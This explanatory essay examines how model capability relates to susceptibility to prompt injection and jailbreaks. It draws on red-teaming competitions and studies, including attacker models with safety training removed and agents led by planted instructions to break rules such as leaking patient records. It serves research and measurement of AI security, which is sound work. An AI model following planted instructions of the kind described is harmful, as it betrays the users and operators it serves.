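Dziemian and colleagues then compared the success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. The correlation was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3), so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was among the more capable models and also the easiest to attack. Kimi K2 had a similar GPQA score of about 85 percent, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8 percent of the time.

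Luck in individual attempts explains very little of this scatter. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were independent, the standard errors would be roughly 0.06 and 0.2 percentage points. They were not really independent, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Even so, a gap of eight points is hard to attribute to chance.

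Other sources of error are harder to measure. Three of the models could not process images, so they were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37, and GPT-5.1 was added partway through. Both problems add differences between models that are unrelated to their susceptibility, though neither makes the ranking worthless.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no relation"

A *p*-value of 0.3 means that if capability and attack success were unrelated, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least as strong as 0.31, positive or negative, about three times in ten. Readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the two are unrelated. A confidence interval helps prevent this mistake by showing which other correlations are compatible with the data.

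The usual method begins by converting *r* to Fisher's *z*, which is ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)). On this scale, the standard error is close to 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. For the competition:

- *z* = −0.32
- standard error = 1/√10 = 0.316
- 95 percent interval for *z* = −0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.316, or −0.94 to 0.30

Converting back gives an interval of about −0.74 to 0.29 for the correlation. The data are compatible with more capable models being much harder to attack, with no relation at all, and with more capable models being somewhat easier to attack. The sample size in this calculation is 13, the number of models. The 272,000 attempts make each model's success rate more precise, but they don't increase that sample size.

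If the 13 models were a narrow sample with a *u* of 0.4, the corrected correlation would be −0.63, close to the −0.6 in the imaginary population. Correcting for range restriction makes the estimate larger but no more certain, because the ends of the interval need the same correction and become −0.94 and 0.60. Someone who already believed that capability brings robustness might look only at the −0.63 and find it convincing.

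Power is the probability that a study will yield a significant result when a relation of a given size exists. With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation in the sampled range is −0.6, the power is about 60 percent. If it is −0.3, the power is about 17 percent, so about five out of six such studies would yield no significant result. Reaching 80 percent power takes about 20 models for a correlation of −0.6 and about 85 for −0.3.

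Low power distorts the significant results too. If the true correlation is −0.3, a 13-model study that finds a significant correlation must have overestimated its strength by more than 80 percent or got the sign wrong. If small studies with significant results attract more attention than those without, the literature will contain strong claims in both directions. Many benchmark comparisons don't include a significance test at all. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found that only 16 percent used statistical tests in their comparisons.

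The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the competition. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks "did not correlate uniformly with model capability". The data support that statement, but not the stronger claim that capability makes no difference.

### The order within a family

Dziemian and colleagues noticed a clearer pattern among models from the same developer. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent on Haiku 4.5, so the success rate rose as capability fell. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier. The researchers suggest that more capable models within a family might be more robust, but that the family and its training recipe matter more than capability.

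Comparing models within a family is a good idea because it removes many differences between developers, but with only five models the evidence is no more than suggestive. If capability made no difference, the three models in one family would still fall into the predicted order one time in six, and the two in the other family one time in two, so both families would do so one time in twelve.

The organisers promised quarterly updates, and many more tests have followed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, lists 19 public challenges on various kinds of misuse since September 2024, with 147 models tested. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for the version that opened in October 2026. The November round tested 24 models, and the share of attempts that succeeded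 ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even 24 models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, since a correlation of −0.31 would have a confidence interval of −0.63 to 0.11.

Gray Swan also turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that it runs on new models. The table compares recent Claude models on two versions of this benchmark and on a separate coding test, which used an automated attacker that had learned from earlier Claude models. The benchmark columns give the percentage chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The coding column gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on.

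| Model | Benchmark, July 2026 | Enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | not tested | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| Fable 5 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 9.70 |
| Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.68 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9 | not reported | 0.30 |

The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and, for Fable 5, from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

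The newer Claude models do not follow the tidy order of the earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, but Opus 5 was harder to attack on all three tests. Sonnet 5 was the easiest to attack in the July column and by far the hardest in the coding test. Fable 5.1, the most capable of the four, was the hardest to attack on the enlarged benchmark and nearly the easiest in the coding test.

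Some of these scores come from more than one model. In the September tests, a safety filter could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it did so in 60 percent of Fable 5's runs. Anthropic found similar attack success with and without the switch, so this probably did not change the ranking much. It still complicates a plot that is supposed to pair each model's capability with its own susceptibility.

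OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is an even clearer example of an unstable order. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of planted instructions, where the average success rates were 3.77 percent against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Someone who saw only one set of results could draw a convincing conclusion about capability and robustness that the other set contradicts.

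### Sixteen models that count as about six

Adding more models from the same families does not fix a small sample, because related models tend to have similar results. A developer's models share training data, methods and often a safeguards budget. A third model from the same developer therefore adds less information than one from an unrelated developer would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For *N* models in families of equal size *m*,

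design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × within-family correlation

effective sample size = *N* / design effect

The within-family correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between families. It ranges from 0, when models in the same family score no more alike than models from different families, to 1, when every model in a family has the same score.

If 16 models come from four families of four, with a within-family correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The 16 models then count as 16 / 2.8, or about 5.7, independent ones. They would count as 4 if models in the same family were identical, and as 16 if they were uncorrelated.

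Suppose the 16 models show a correlation of −0.6 between capability and attack success. If the models are treated as independent, the interval is −0.84 to −0.15, so the correlation appears to be negative. With an effective sample size of 5.7 instead of 16, the interval widens to −0.95 to 0.46, and the correlation could be negative or positive.

The effective sample size of 5.7 is strictly correct for estimating an average. It applies to a correlation when capability is also the same throughout each family. If capability varies within families, related models provide more information, and the design effect is better approximated using the product of the two variables' within-family correlations. If both correlations are 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.08 and the effective sample size is about 7.7. The interval is then −0.92 to 0.21, which still includes zero.

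This affects the competition's 13 models less, because they include three Claude models, two GPT models, two Nova models and six others with no close relative in the sample. Adapting the simple formula to families of unequal size, and again assuming a within-family correlation of 0.6, gives an effective sample size of about 9. The interval then widens from [−0.74, 0.29] to about [−0.81, 0.45]. The sample has too few related models to estimate the within-family correlation well.

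### Measuring how alike two models are

Grouping models by developer is easy but crude. Two companies may start from the same openly available base model, or train on text generated by the same third model. A single company may also change its methods completely between releases. Published information about base models and training can improve the grouping, but developers of closed models often disclose little.

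Researchers can also compare what models produce. One approach looks at shared mistakes. Two strong models will give many of the same right answers simply because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers says more about whether they are alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculate how often both give the same wrong answer. They then compare this with the rate expected by chance:

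κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models give the same wrong answer in 30 percent of these cases and chance predicts 20 percent, κ is 0.125. Allowing for chance matters because almost every model is prone to certain wrong answers.

Tieman and Markou's main measure uses text compression and needs no answer key. A compression program saves space by finding patterns, so two responses with a lot of shared structure take little more space compressed together than one does alone. If each response shrinks to 100 bytes, a combined size of 110 bytes gives a distance of 0.1, and a combined size of 190 gives 0.9. Tieman and Markou also shuffle the bytes of every response and repeat the calculation to remove similarities due only to length or character frequency. Another method, PhyloLM, compares how often models produce the same tokens, the short pieces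 of text that make up their output.

Tieman and Markou calculated the compression measure from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then tested whether it predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, holding capability and similarity of meaning fixed. Models whose writing differed more shared fewer mistakes on all ten, but the average partial correlation was a modest −0.22, with an interval of −0.31 to −0.12.

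Tieman and Markou's way of calculating that interval is useful for attack studies too. The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. They therefore drew repeated random samples of models instead of pairs. A researcher correlating capability with attack success can similarly draw whole model families, although with only four families the interval will be rough.

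A table of similarities can also give an effective number of models, but the result depends on the formula. Tieman and Markou use the Vendi score, which equals the number of models when all are completely different and 1 when all are identical. For the 16 models above, with a similarity of 0.6 within families and 0 between them, the Vendi score is about 10.2. The design effect gives 5.7 for the same table because it measures the uncertainty of an average, while the Vendi score measures variety. Using 10.2 to calculate a confidence interval for an average would therefore make the interval too narrow.

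It is also unclear how well similar writing or shared mistakes predict similar susceptibility, the similarity that matters here. Two comparisons from the competition provide limited evidence. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, 30 percent worked on Kimi K2 with thinking enabled and 35 percent on the version without it. But 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Grouping models by developer would treat both pairs as equally similar.

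## Studying only released models

Even a large and varied sample of released models can mislead, because developers hold back some models that would be too easy to misuse. When capability and robustness both affect release, they can be correlated among released models even if they are unrelated among all the models developers train. This selection can also hide a real correlation or reverse its sign.

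### Berkson's hospital patients

Medical researchers have known about this problem since Berkson warned about studies of hospital patients in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). His example, according to Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in medical research, was whether gallbladder disease might cause diabetes. Studying only inpatients produced a false association between the two.

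A made-up example shows how this can happen. In a town of 10,000 people, a tenth have gallbladder disease and a tenth have diabetes, and the two diseases are unrelated. The hospital admits 10 percent of the people with neither disease, 50 percent of those with one and 75 percent of those with both.

| | In the town | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 75 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 450 |
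| Diabetes only | 900 | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 810 |

In the town, 10 percent of people with gallbladder disease have diabetes, the same as everyone else. In the hospital, 14 percent of the gallbladder patients have diabetes (75 of 525), compared with 36 percent of the other patients (450 of 1,260). Gallbladder disease seems to protect the hospital's patients from diabetes because those without it must be there for some other reason, which for many of them is diabetes.

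Admission here is a collider, a variable with two causes. Looking only at people who share one value of a collider can create a correlation between its causes or change an existing one, unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes a misleading correlation.

*Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a case from the 1950s in which a Professor Henschen used autopsy data to claim that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. Two critics replied with a numerical example in which the diseases were unrelated among the living, but different risks of death alone produced a negative correlation among autopsied patients. The example showed that such a correlation was poor evidence of a link between the diseases, though it did not prove that they were unrelated.

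### How a model gets into a study

In a causal diagram for AI models, capability and robustness each have an arrow to release, release has an arrow to being noticed, and being noticed has an arrow to being tested. Capability also has a direct arrow to being noticed, because researchers want to test the models at the top of the leaderboards. Robustness may have one too, since a model with a reputation for being easy to jailbreak is a tempting subject.

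*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) explains that selecting on a consequence of a collider induces the same kind of bias as selecting on the collider itself. A researcher who includes every model with published test results has therefore also selected on release, even without thinking about it.

Company policies are good evidence for the two arrows into release. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds that companies typically apply in sequence. They first assess whether a model has abilities that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, whether safeguards make it safe enough to deploy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, which share elements including capability thresholds and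 deployment safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a current example, sets capability levels for help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model below these levels counts as an acceptable misuse risk because it should lack the ability to contribute much to serious harm. Google can release a model that reaches one of these levels only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The evidence for that judgment can include how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks.

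Google also considers how widely it plans to release the model and whether competitors already offer something equally capable with weaker safeguards, so the required robustness varies. These policies concern a few severe kinds of harm, and a model could have strong protections against helping with bioweapons and still follow instructions planted in an email. Robustness to prompt injection therefore probably affects release decisions less than robustness to jailbreaks that seek dangerous knowledge.

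Sometimes a company releases only the better protected version of a model to the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A study of publicly available models will therefore include Fable but leave out a version with the same capability and fewer safeguards. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), which kept that model out of such studies altogether, at least for a time.

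But a company that finds a model too easy to misuse will often fix it instead of shelving it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that level requires stronger safeguards before release. The company strengthened the protections and released the model. If this is the usual pattern, higher capability leads companies to add safeguards, which make the released model more robust. Any resulting correlation between capability and robustness would reflect a real effect of capability, working through company policy. It would not be selection bias, which comes from models and versions that are never released.

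### Three release rules

The release rule determines whether selection makes capable models look more or less robust. Let *A* be a model's capability and *R* its robustness, each measured in standard deviations from the average of all trained models. Assume that *A* and *R* are normally distributed and independent, so their correlation among all trained models is 0.

Under a trade-off rule, developers release a model if *A* + *R* is above 1. They can release a very capable model even if it is fairly easy to attack, and a very robust one even if its capability is fairly low. The correlation among released models follows in five steps.

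1. Let *S* = *A* + *R* and *D* = *A* − *R*. Each has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Their covariance is the variance of *A* minus the variance of *R*, which is 0, and because everything is normal, this makes *S* and *D* independent.
2. *S* has a standard deviation of √2, so the bar of 1 is 1/√2, or 0.707, standard deviations above its average. About 24 percent of models clear it.
3. Cutting off everything below a bar multiplies the variance of a normal variable by *k* = 1 − *λ*(*λ* − *c*). Here *c* is the height of the bar in standard deviations, and *λ* is the normal density at *c* divided by the share of models above it. With *c* = 0.707, *λ* is 0.311 / 0.240 = 1.296 and *k* is 0.237. The variance of *S* among released models is therefore 2 × 0.237 = 0.474.
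4. The rule does not affect *D*, because *D* is independent of *S*. Its variance is still 2.
5. Since *A* = (*S* + *D*)/2 and *R* = (*S* − *D*)/2, the covariance of *A* and *R* is (0.474 − 2)/4 = −0.382, and each has a variance of (0.474 + 2)/4 = 0.618. The correlation is −0.382 / 0.618, or about −0.62.

*A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* gives a similar example about film actors. Actors usually need either unusual talent or unusual looks to become famous, so the two traits are negatively correlated among famous actors even if they are unrelated in the general population.

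Under a matching rule, developers release a model only if *R* is above *A*, so more capable models need to be more robust. Half of all models qualify. This time the rule cuts *D* at its average, which reduces its variance to 0.727 and leaves the variance of *S* at 2. The correlation is (2 − 0.727) / (2 + 0.727), or about +0.47.

If developers instead set a separate bar for each trait, the correlation stays at 0. Knowing that a released model has high capability reveals nothing about its robustness, because it had to clear the same robustness bar as every other released model. (If the traits were correlated to begin with, separate bars would usually weaken the correlation by narrowing both ranges.)

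The table also gives the correlations with susceptibility, which have the opposite signs.

| Release rule | Share released | Capability and robustness | Capability and susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off: *A* + *R* above 1 | 24% | −0.62 | +0.62 |
| Matching: *R* above *A* | 50% | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| Separate bars for *A* and *R* | depends on the bars | 0 | 0 |

Different researchers could conclude from the same trained models that capability makes models more vulnerable, makes them safer, or makes no difference.

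Google's policy doesn't quite fit any of these rules. It roughly lets developers release weak models regardless of robustness, but requires models above a capability threshold to meet a robustness threshold too. If both thresholds are set at the average, developers release 75 percent of models, and the correlation between capability and robustness is +0.30. If both are one standard deviation above the average, developers release 87 percent, and the correlation is only +0.09. A policy that restricts only the most capable models might therefore produce very little bias in a study that covers a wide range of capability.

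Customers and researchers probably choose models by something closer to the trade-off rule, since a model usually needs to be good at something to attract attention. That would push the correlation the other way. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and this may differ between closed models and ones anyone can download.

### When the traits are already correlated

The same derivation works when capability and robustness have a correlation of ρ among all trained models. *S* and *D* are still independent, but their variances are 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ). Their ratio is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and half the natural logarithm of that ratio is Fisher's *z*, the transformed correlation used for the earlier confidence intervals. Multiplying the variance of *S* by *k* therefore adds ½ ln *k* to *z*, whatever ρ is.

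If 24 percent of models clear the trade-off rule's bar for *A* + *R*, selection lowers *z* by 0.72. The matching rule raises it by 0.51. If the true correlation between capability and robustness is +0.3 (*z* = 0.31), the trade-off rule lowers *z* to −0.41, a correlation of −0.39. A researcher studying only the released models would then find that more capable models are moderately less robust, when in fact they are somewhat more robust.

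### A correlation that changes sign

Correlations between real model scores can be just as sensitive to which models a researcher includes. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models on six benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries). The rank correlation between MATH and MuSR was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 of them, with a 95 percent interval of −0.71 to −0.54.

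The 188 models in the subset were those with publicly available scores for every part of each benchmark. Sha and Zhao note that this subset contains too many well-known models and too few obscure ones. All 15 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated on the full leaderboard, but six were significantly negatively correlated in the subset.

They attribute the reversal largely to model size. Larger models generally do better on both benchmarks, so a sample with a wide range of sizes tends to show a positive correlation. Most models in the subset are large, with 111 having 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 50 having more.

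Size does not seem to explain most of the difference, though. When Sha and Zhao controlled for it, the correlation was +0.32 among the 3,502 leaderboard models whose size they could determine and −0.63 in the subset. This narrowed the gap between the correlations only from about 1.13 to 0.95. The correlation was also positive in each of seven parts of the leaderboard, some of them defined by size, but it was −0.68 among the subset's models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or differences in training style account for the rest.

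The negative correlation could be due to collider bias. If models become well known by being good at either mathematics or reasoning, we should expect a negative correlation among well-known models. The normal model gives a rough estimate of this effect: choosing the 4 percent of models with the highest combined scores would turn a correlation of +0.5 into about −0.44. Even that extreme rule would not produce a correlation as negative as −0.64.

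Another possible explanation is that some developers train heavily on mathematics at the expense of other kinds of reasoning, and their models may be more common in the subset. Nobody chose the 188 models by a known rule, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because MATH and MuSR both measure capability, the result is not direct evidence about robustness. But it shows that a precisely estimated correlation across 188 models can have the opposite sign from the correlation in the population they came from. Studies of attacks usually use far fewer models and choose them no more systematically.

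### Adding models that nobody released

The most direct remedy is to study models that were not released. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* similarly advises medical researchers to draw subjects from the general population instead of from a hospital.

Adding a few unreleased models to the sample can greatly reduce the bias if a researcher picks them at random. Under the trade-off rule, the correlation among released models is −0.62. Adding a random tenth of the unreleased models brings it to −0.09, although three-quarters of the sample would still be released models. The effect is this large because most of the added models are below average on at least one trait, and many on both.

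Adding only the near misses helps much less. If developers share every unreleased model with *A* + *R* between 0 and 1, the researcher gets more than three times as many additional models, but the correlation only improves to −0.47. Developers seem more likely to share models that nearly qualified than those that fell far short, so this may be the realistic version of the remedy.

Companies also have versions of their models with weaker safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic tests "safety-off" variants to find out what a model can do without its safety training. These variants help measure capability, but including them does not correct the bias. If a researcher adds, for every released model, a twin with the same capability and a robustness two standard deviations lower, the correlation under the trade-off rule shrinks from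 −0.62 to −0.38. The bias looks smaller only because robustness now varies more; its covariance with capability has not changed.

Models that academics train for research avoid the commercial filter. But most are small, so they may lack the ability to do the harmful task, which would bring back the floor effect.

A researcher who has collected unreleased models can still easily lose the benefit of the wider sample by dropping the models that no company would deploy, to compare like with like, or by including release status as a control variable in a regression. Both choices condition on the collider. Under the trade-off rule, the correlation is −0.62 among released models and −0.30 among unreleased ones, although it is 0 across all models.

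### Weighting by the probability of release

A researcher who can't study unreleased models can try to correct for their absence by weighting the released ones. Each released model gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of release, so a model that had a one in ten chance of being released counts as ten models.

| Kind of model | Chance of release | Number released | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
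| Capable and robust | 80% | 80 | 1.25 |
| Capable, not robust | 40% | 40 | 2.5 |
| Weak but robust | 40% | 40 | 2.5 |
| Weak, not robust | 10% | 10 | 10 |

Among the released models, 67 percent of the capable ones are robust, compared with 80 percent of the weak ones. Multiplying the number of released models of each kind by its weight gives 100 of each again, and the difference disappears.

This example needs weights only because of how capability and robustness combine to affect a model's chance of release. If weak models that were not robust had a 20 percent chance of release, capability would double the chance of release for both robust and non-robust models. Among released models, 67 percent of both the capable and the weak ones would then be robust, so capability and robustness would be uncorrelated even without weights.

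Outsiders do not know these probabilities. Estimating them requires information about models that were candidates for release but stayed private, which outsiders also lack. A developer could perhaps estimate them for its own models, but it would have to decide which versions count as candidates. A company may save thousands of intermediate versions during training and never consider most of them for release.

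Weights also fail when a kind of model has no chance of release. Under the trade-off rule, a model with below-average capability and below-average robustness is never released, so the sample contains no such models to weight.

Weighting makes an estimate noisier even when the weights are correct. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example, the 170 released models have an effective sample size of 400² / 1,625, or about 98. A study of 17 models in the same proportions would include only one weak model that was not robust, and it would carry a quarter of the total weight.

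### How much selection would it take?

When the release rule is unknown, a researcher can run a sensitivity analysis, which works out how the result would change under several plausible rules. This can show whether a conclusion depends on assuming no selection, but it does not produce a corrected correlation.

In the competition with 13 models, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, so the correlation between capability and robustness was +0.31, or a *z* of 0.32. If the models had been selected for release by a trade-off rule that 24 percent of trained models pass, the *z* among all trained models would be 0.32 + 0.72 = 1.04. Under the matching rule, it would be 0.32 − 0.51 = −0.19. Converted back to correlations between capability and susceptibility, these values are −0.78 and +0.18.

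Those figures don't include the uncertainty from having only 13 models. Applying the same shifts to the ends of the original confidence interval widens the range to between −0.93 and 0.67, which rules out very little. A stricter release rule would widen it further.

If capability and vulnerability were unrelated across all models, selection would produce a correlation of −0.31 among released models only if developers held back the 26 percent whose capability most exceeded their robustness. That may be more than they actually hold back, but it is hard to rule out without a count of unreleased models. A correlation of −0.8 would be much harder to explain this way, since developers would have to hold back about 98 percent of models.

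### When no correction is needed

A reader could reasonably object to correcting for the absence of unreleased models, since nobody is attacked through them. Only released models matter to a hospital choosing an assistant or an insurer estimating today's losses. If the more capable released models are easier to attack, the uncorrected correlation describes the market accurately, and correcting it would give the correlation for a set that includes models nobody can buy.

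This is right, and it also applies to Sha and Zhao's result. They advise someone choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect higher MATH scores to go with lower MuSR scores, and someone comparing a wide range of sizes to expect the two scores to rise together. Each correlation describes the group of models it was computed on. A descriptive study still has to define its group, because "released models" could mean every downloadable model or only the famous ones.

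Forecasts about future releases may not need a correction either, but they depend on the release rule staying the same. Google changed its rule in April 2026, when it added a tier of capability levels for significant risks that fall short of its existing thresholds. If a government required every released model to meet the same robustness standard, a correlation that came from the trade-off rule could shrink towards zero without any change in how capability affects robustness.

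This defence doesn't work for a laboratory that wants to know whether making its next model more capable will also make it more robust. The laboratory has to decide whether to release that model, so it needs to know about models that failed as well as those that passed.

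## The attacker's strength and the choice of attacks

A laboratory that tested every model it had trained, released or not, would still have to choose an attacker, because an attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had language models plant instructions in the data that other models read, in 100 scenarios. Three weaker Gemini models never hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios.

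Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that researchers should define first. The definition should specify which harmful requests matter, what counts as success, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. They argue that comparing rates with different definitions is like comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate.

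### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker and the target separately. They tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse to take part. They used four published jailbreak methods, allowed up to 25 tries per request, and kept the best method's result for each pair.

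An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its capability, measured by its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 0.62, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

They summarised the pattern with a line in log-odds:

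log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The gap is the log-odds of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the log-odds of the target's. When the two scores are equal, the gap is zero and the line gives a success rate of 31 percent. Panfilov and colleagues used the line to forecast how often people will succeed against future models, assuming that a human attacker would score 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.95, the human would succeed 11 percent of the time.

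### A fixed attacker and a matched one

The table uses this line to calculate success rates, in percent, for five imaginary targets.

| Target's score | Attacker scoring 0.60 | Attacker scoring 0.90 | Attacker with the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 65 | 98 | 31 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 95 | 31 |
| 0.60 | 31 | 91 | 31 |
| 0.70 | 17 | 82 | 31 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 65 | 31 |

Every column has the same targets. With the weaker fixed attacker, capability and attack success have a correlation of −0.99, and the most capable target looks very safe. With an attacker matched to each target, capability makes no difference to attack success.

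The right design depends on the question. A fixed attacker is the right choice for testing whether a more capable model resists the same attacks better. A regulator who wants to know how often attacks will succeed next year could extend the first column only if attackers stopped improving, but they will probably have newer models to help them.

Kurakin and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison with real models. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 tries.

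| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Target's own model attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 83 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash looks fairly robust against a weak attacker and quite vulnerable against a strong one, so the choice of attacker matters a great deal. Matching the attacker to the target evened out the results in the imaginary example, but it does not do so here, because Argon is still much harder to attack than 3.6 Flash.

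The capability gap also doesn't explain the results for three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They do well on capability benchmarks, yet even Gemini 3.6 Flash hijacked each of them in more than 90 percent of scenarios. My best guess is that the difference comes from training, and that Google may have done more to train its newer models to ignore planted instructions.

### Limits of the fitted line

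In Panfilov and colleagues' data, attack success varies widely between targets even when the capability gap is the same. They fitted a separate line to each of 27 targets. When attacker and target have equal scores, these lines imply a success rate of about 2 percent against Llama 2 7B and 95 percent against Qwen2.5 32B. Llama 2 7B is one of four early Llama models that were far more robust than their capability would suggest, and the researchers left all four out of the forecast.

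The forecast line is also hard to reconcile with the lines for the other 23 targets. Its intercept is −0.79, but 19 of the 23 have positive intercepts, and their median is 1.23. An intercept of 1.23 gives a 77 percent success rate when attacker and target are evenly matched, compared with 31 percent for the forecast line. For Qwen2.5 72B, which scores 0.63, the forecast line gives an attacker scoring 0.60 a 27 percent chance of success, while the target's own line gives 93 percent. The imaginary table therefore illustrates the pattern, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

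The separate lines are better evidence about attackers than about targets, because each line holds the target fixed and shows only what happens as the attacker gets stronger. Testing whether more capable targets are more robust requires comparing targets with each other. But every target that clearly outscored the strongest attacker was a closed commercial model, so those companies' safeguards could partly explain the sharp fall in attack success beyond that point.

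MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 succeeded against Argon about equally often (3.1 and 3.3 percent of the time), although GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on a hacking benchmark and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent.

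### Different targets, different best attacks

Even with the attacker's general strength held fixed, the type of attack can change how two models compare. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that no single type was the strongest against all of its targets. A cheap attack that relied on one persuasive message succeeded 7.63 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.42 percent against Fable 5, an 18-fold difference. Across the two types of attack that every model faced, the rates were 8.19 and 2.72 percent, a threefold difference. (Fable 5.1 was the easiest of the three models to jailbreak in this study, though it did best of the Claude models on Gray Swan's enlarged prompt injection benchmark.)

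Panfilov and colleagues similarly found that the least effective method overall did comparatively well against the better protected models. A researcher who tested every model with only the best overall method would therefore tend to underestimate how vulnerable the better protected ones are.

The obvious remedy is to let the attacker choose a different attack for each model. *False Floors* (2026) compares such an attacker with one that had to use the same attack on every model. Choosing separately raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points overall, but lowered it for GPT-4o. The researchers chose attacks using one set of runs and measured success on another, because otherwise an attack that did well by chance in the first set would have looked better than it was.

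### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Much of the debate about capability and robustness relies on a competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The participants did not know which model they were attacking.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, adding new ones each week. Each scenario gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules. One agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to show a patient anyone else's records. Another sold insulin and was not allowed to charge more than the legal price. Participants won by making an agent break its rules. In some scenarios they talked to the agent directly, and in others they planted instructions in material it would read.

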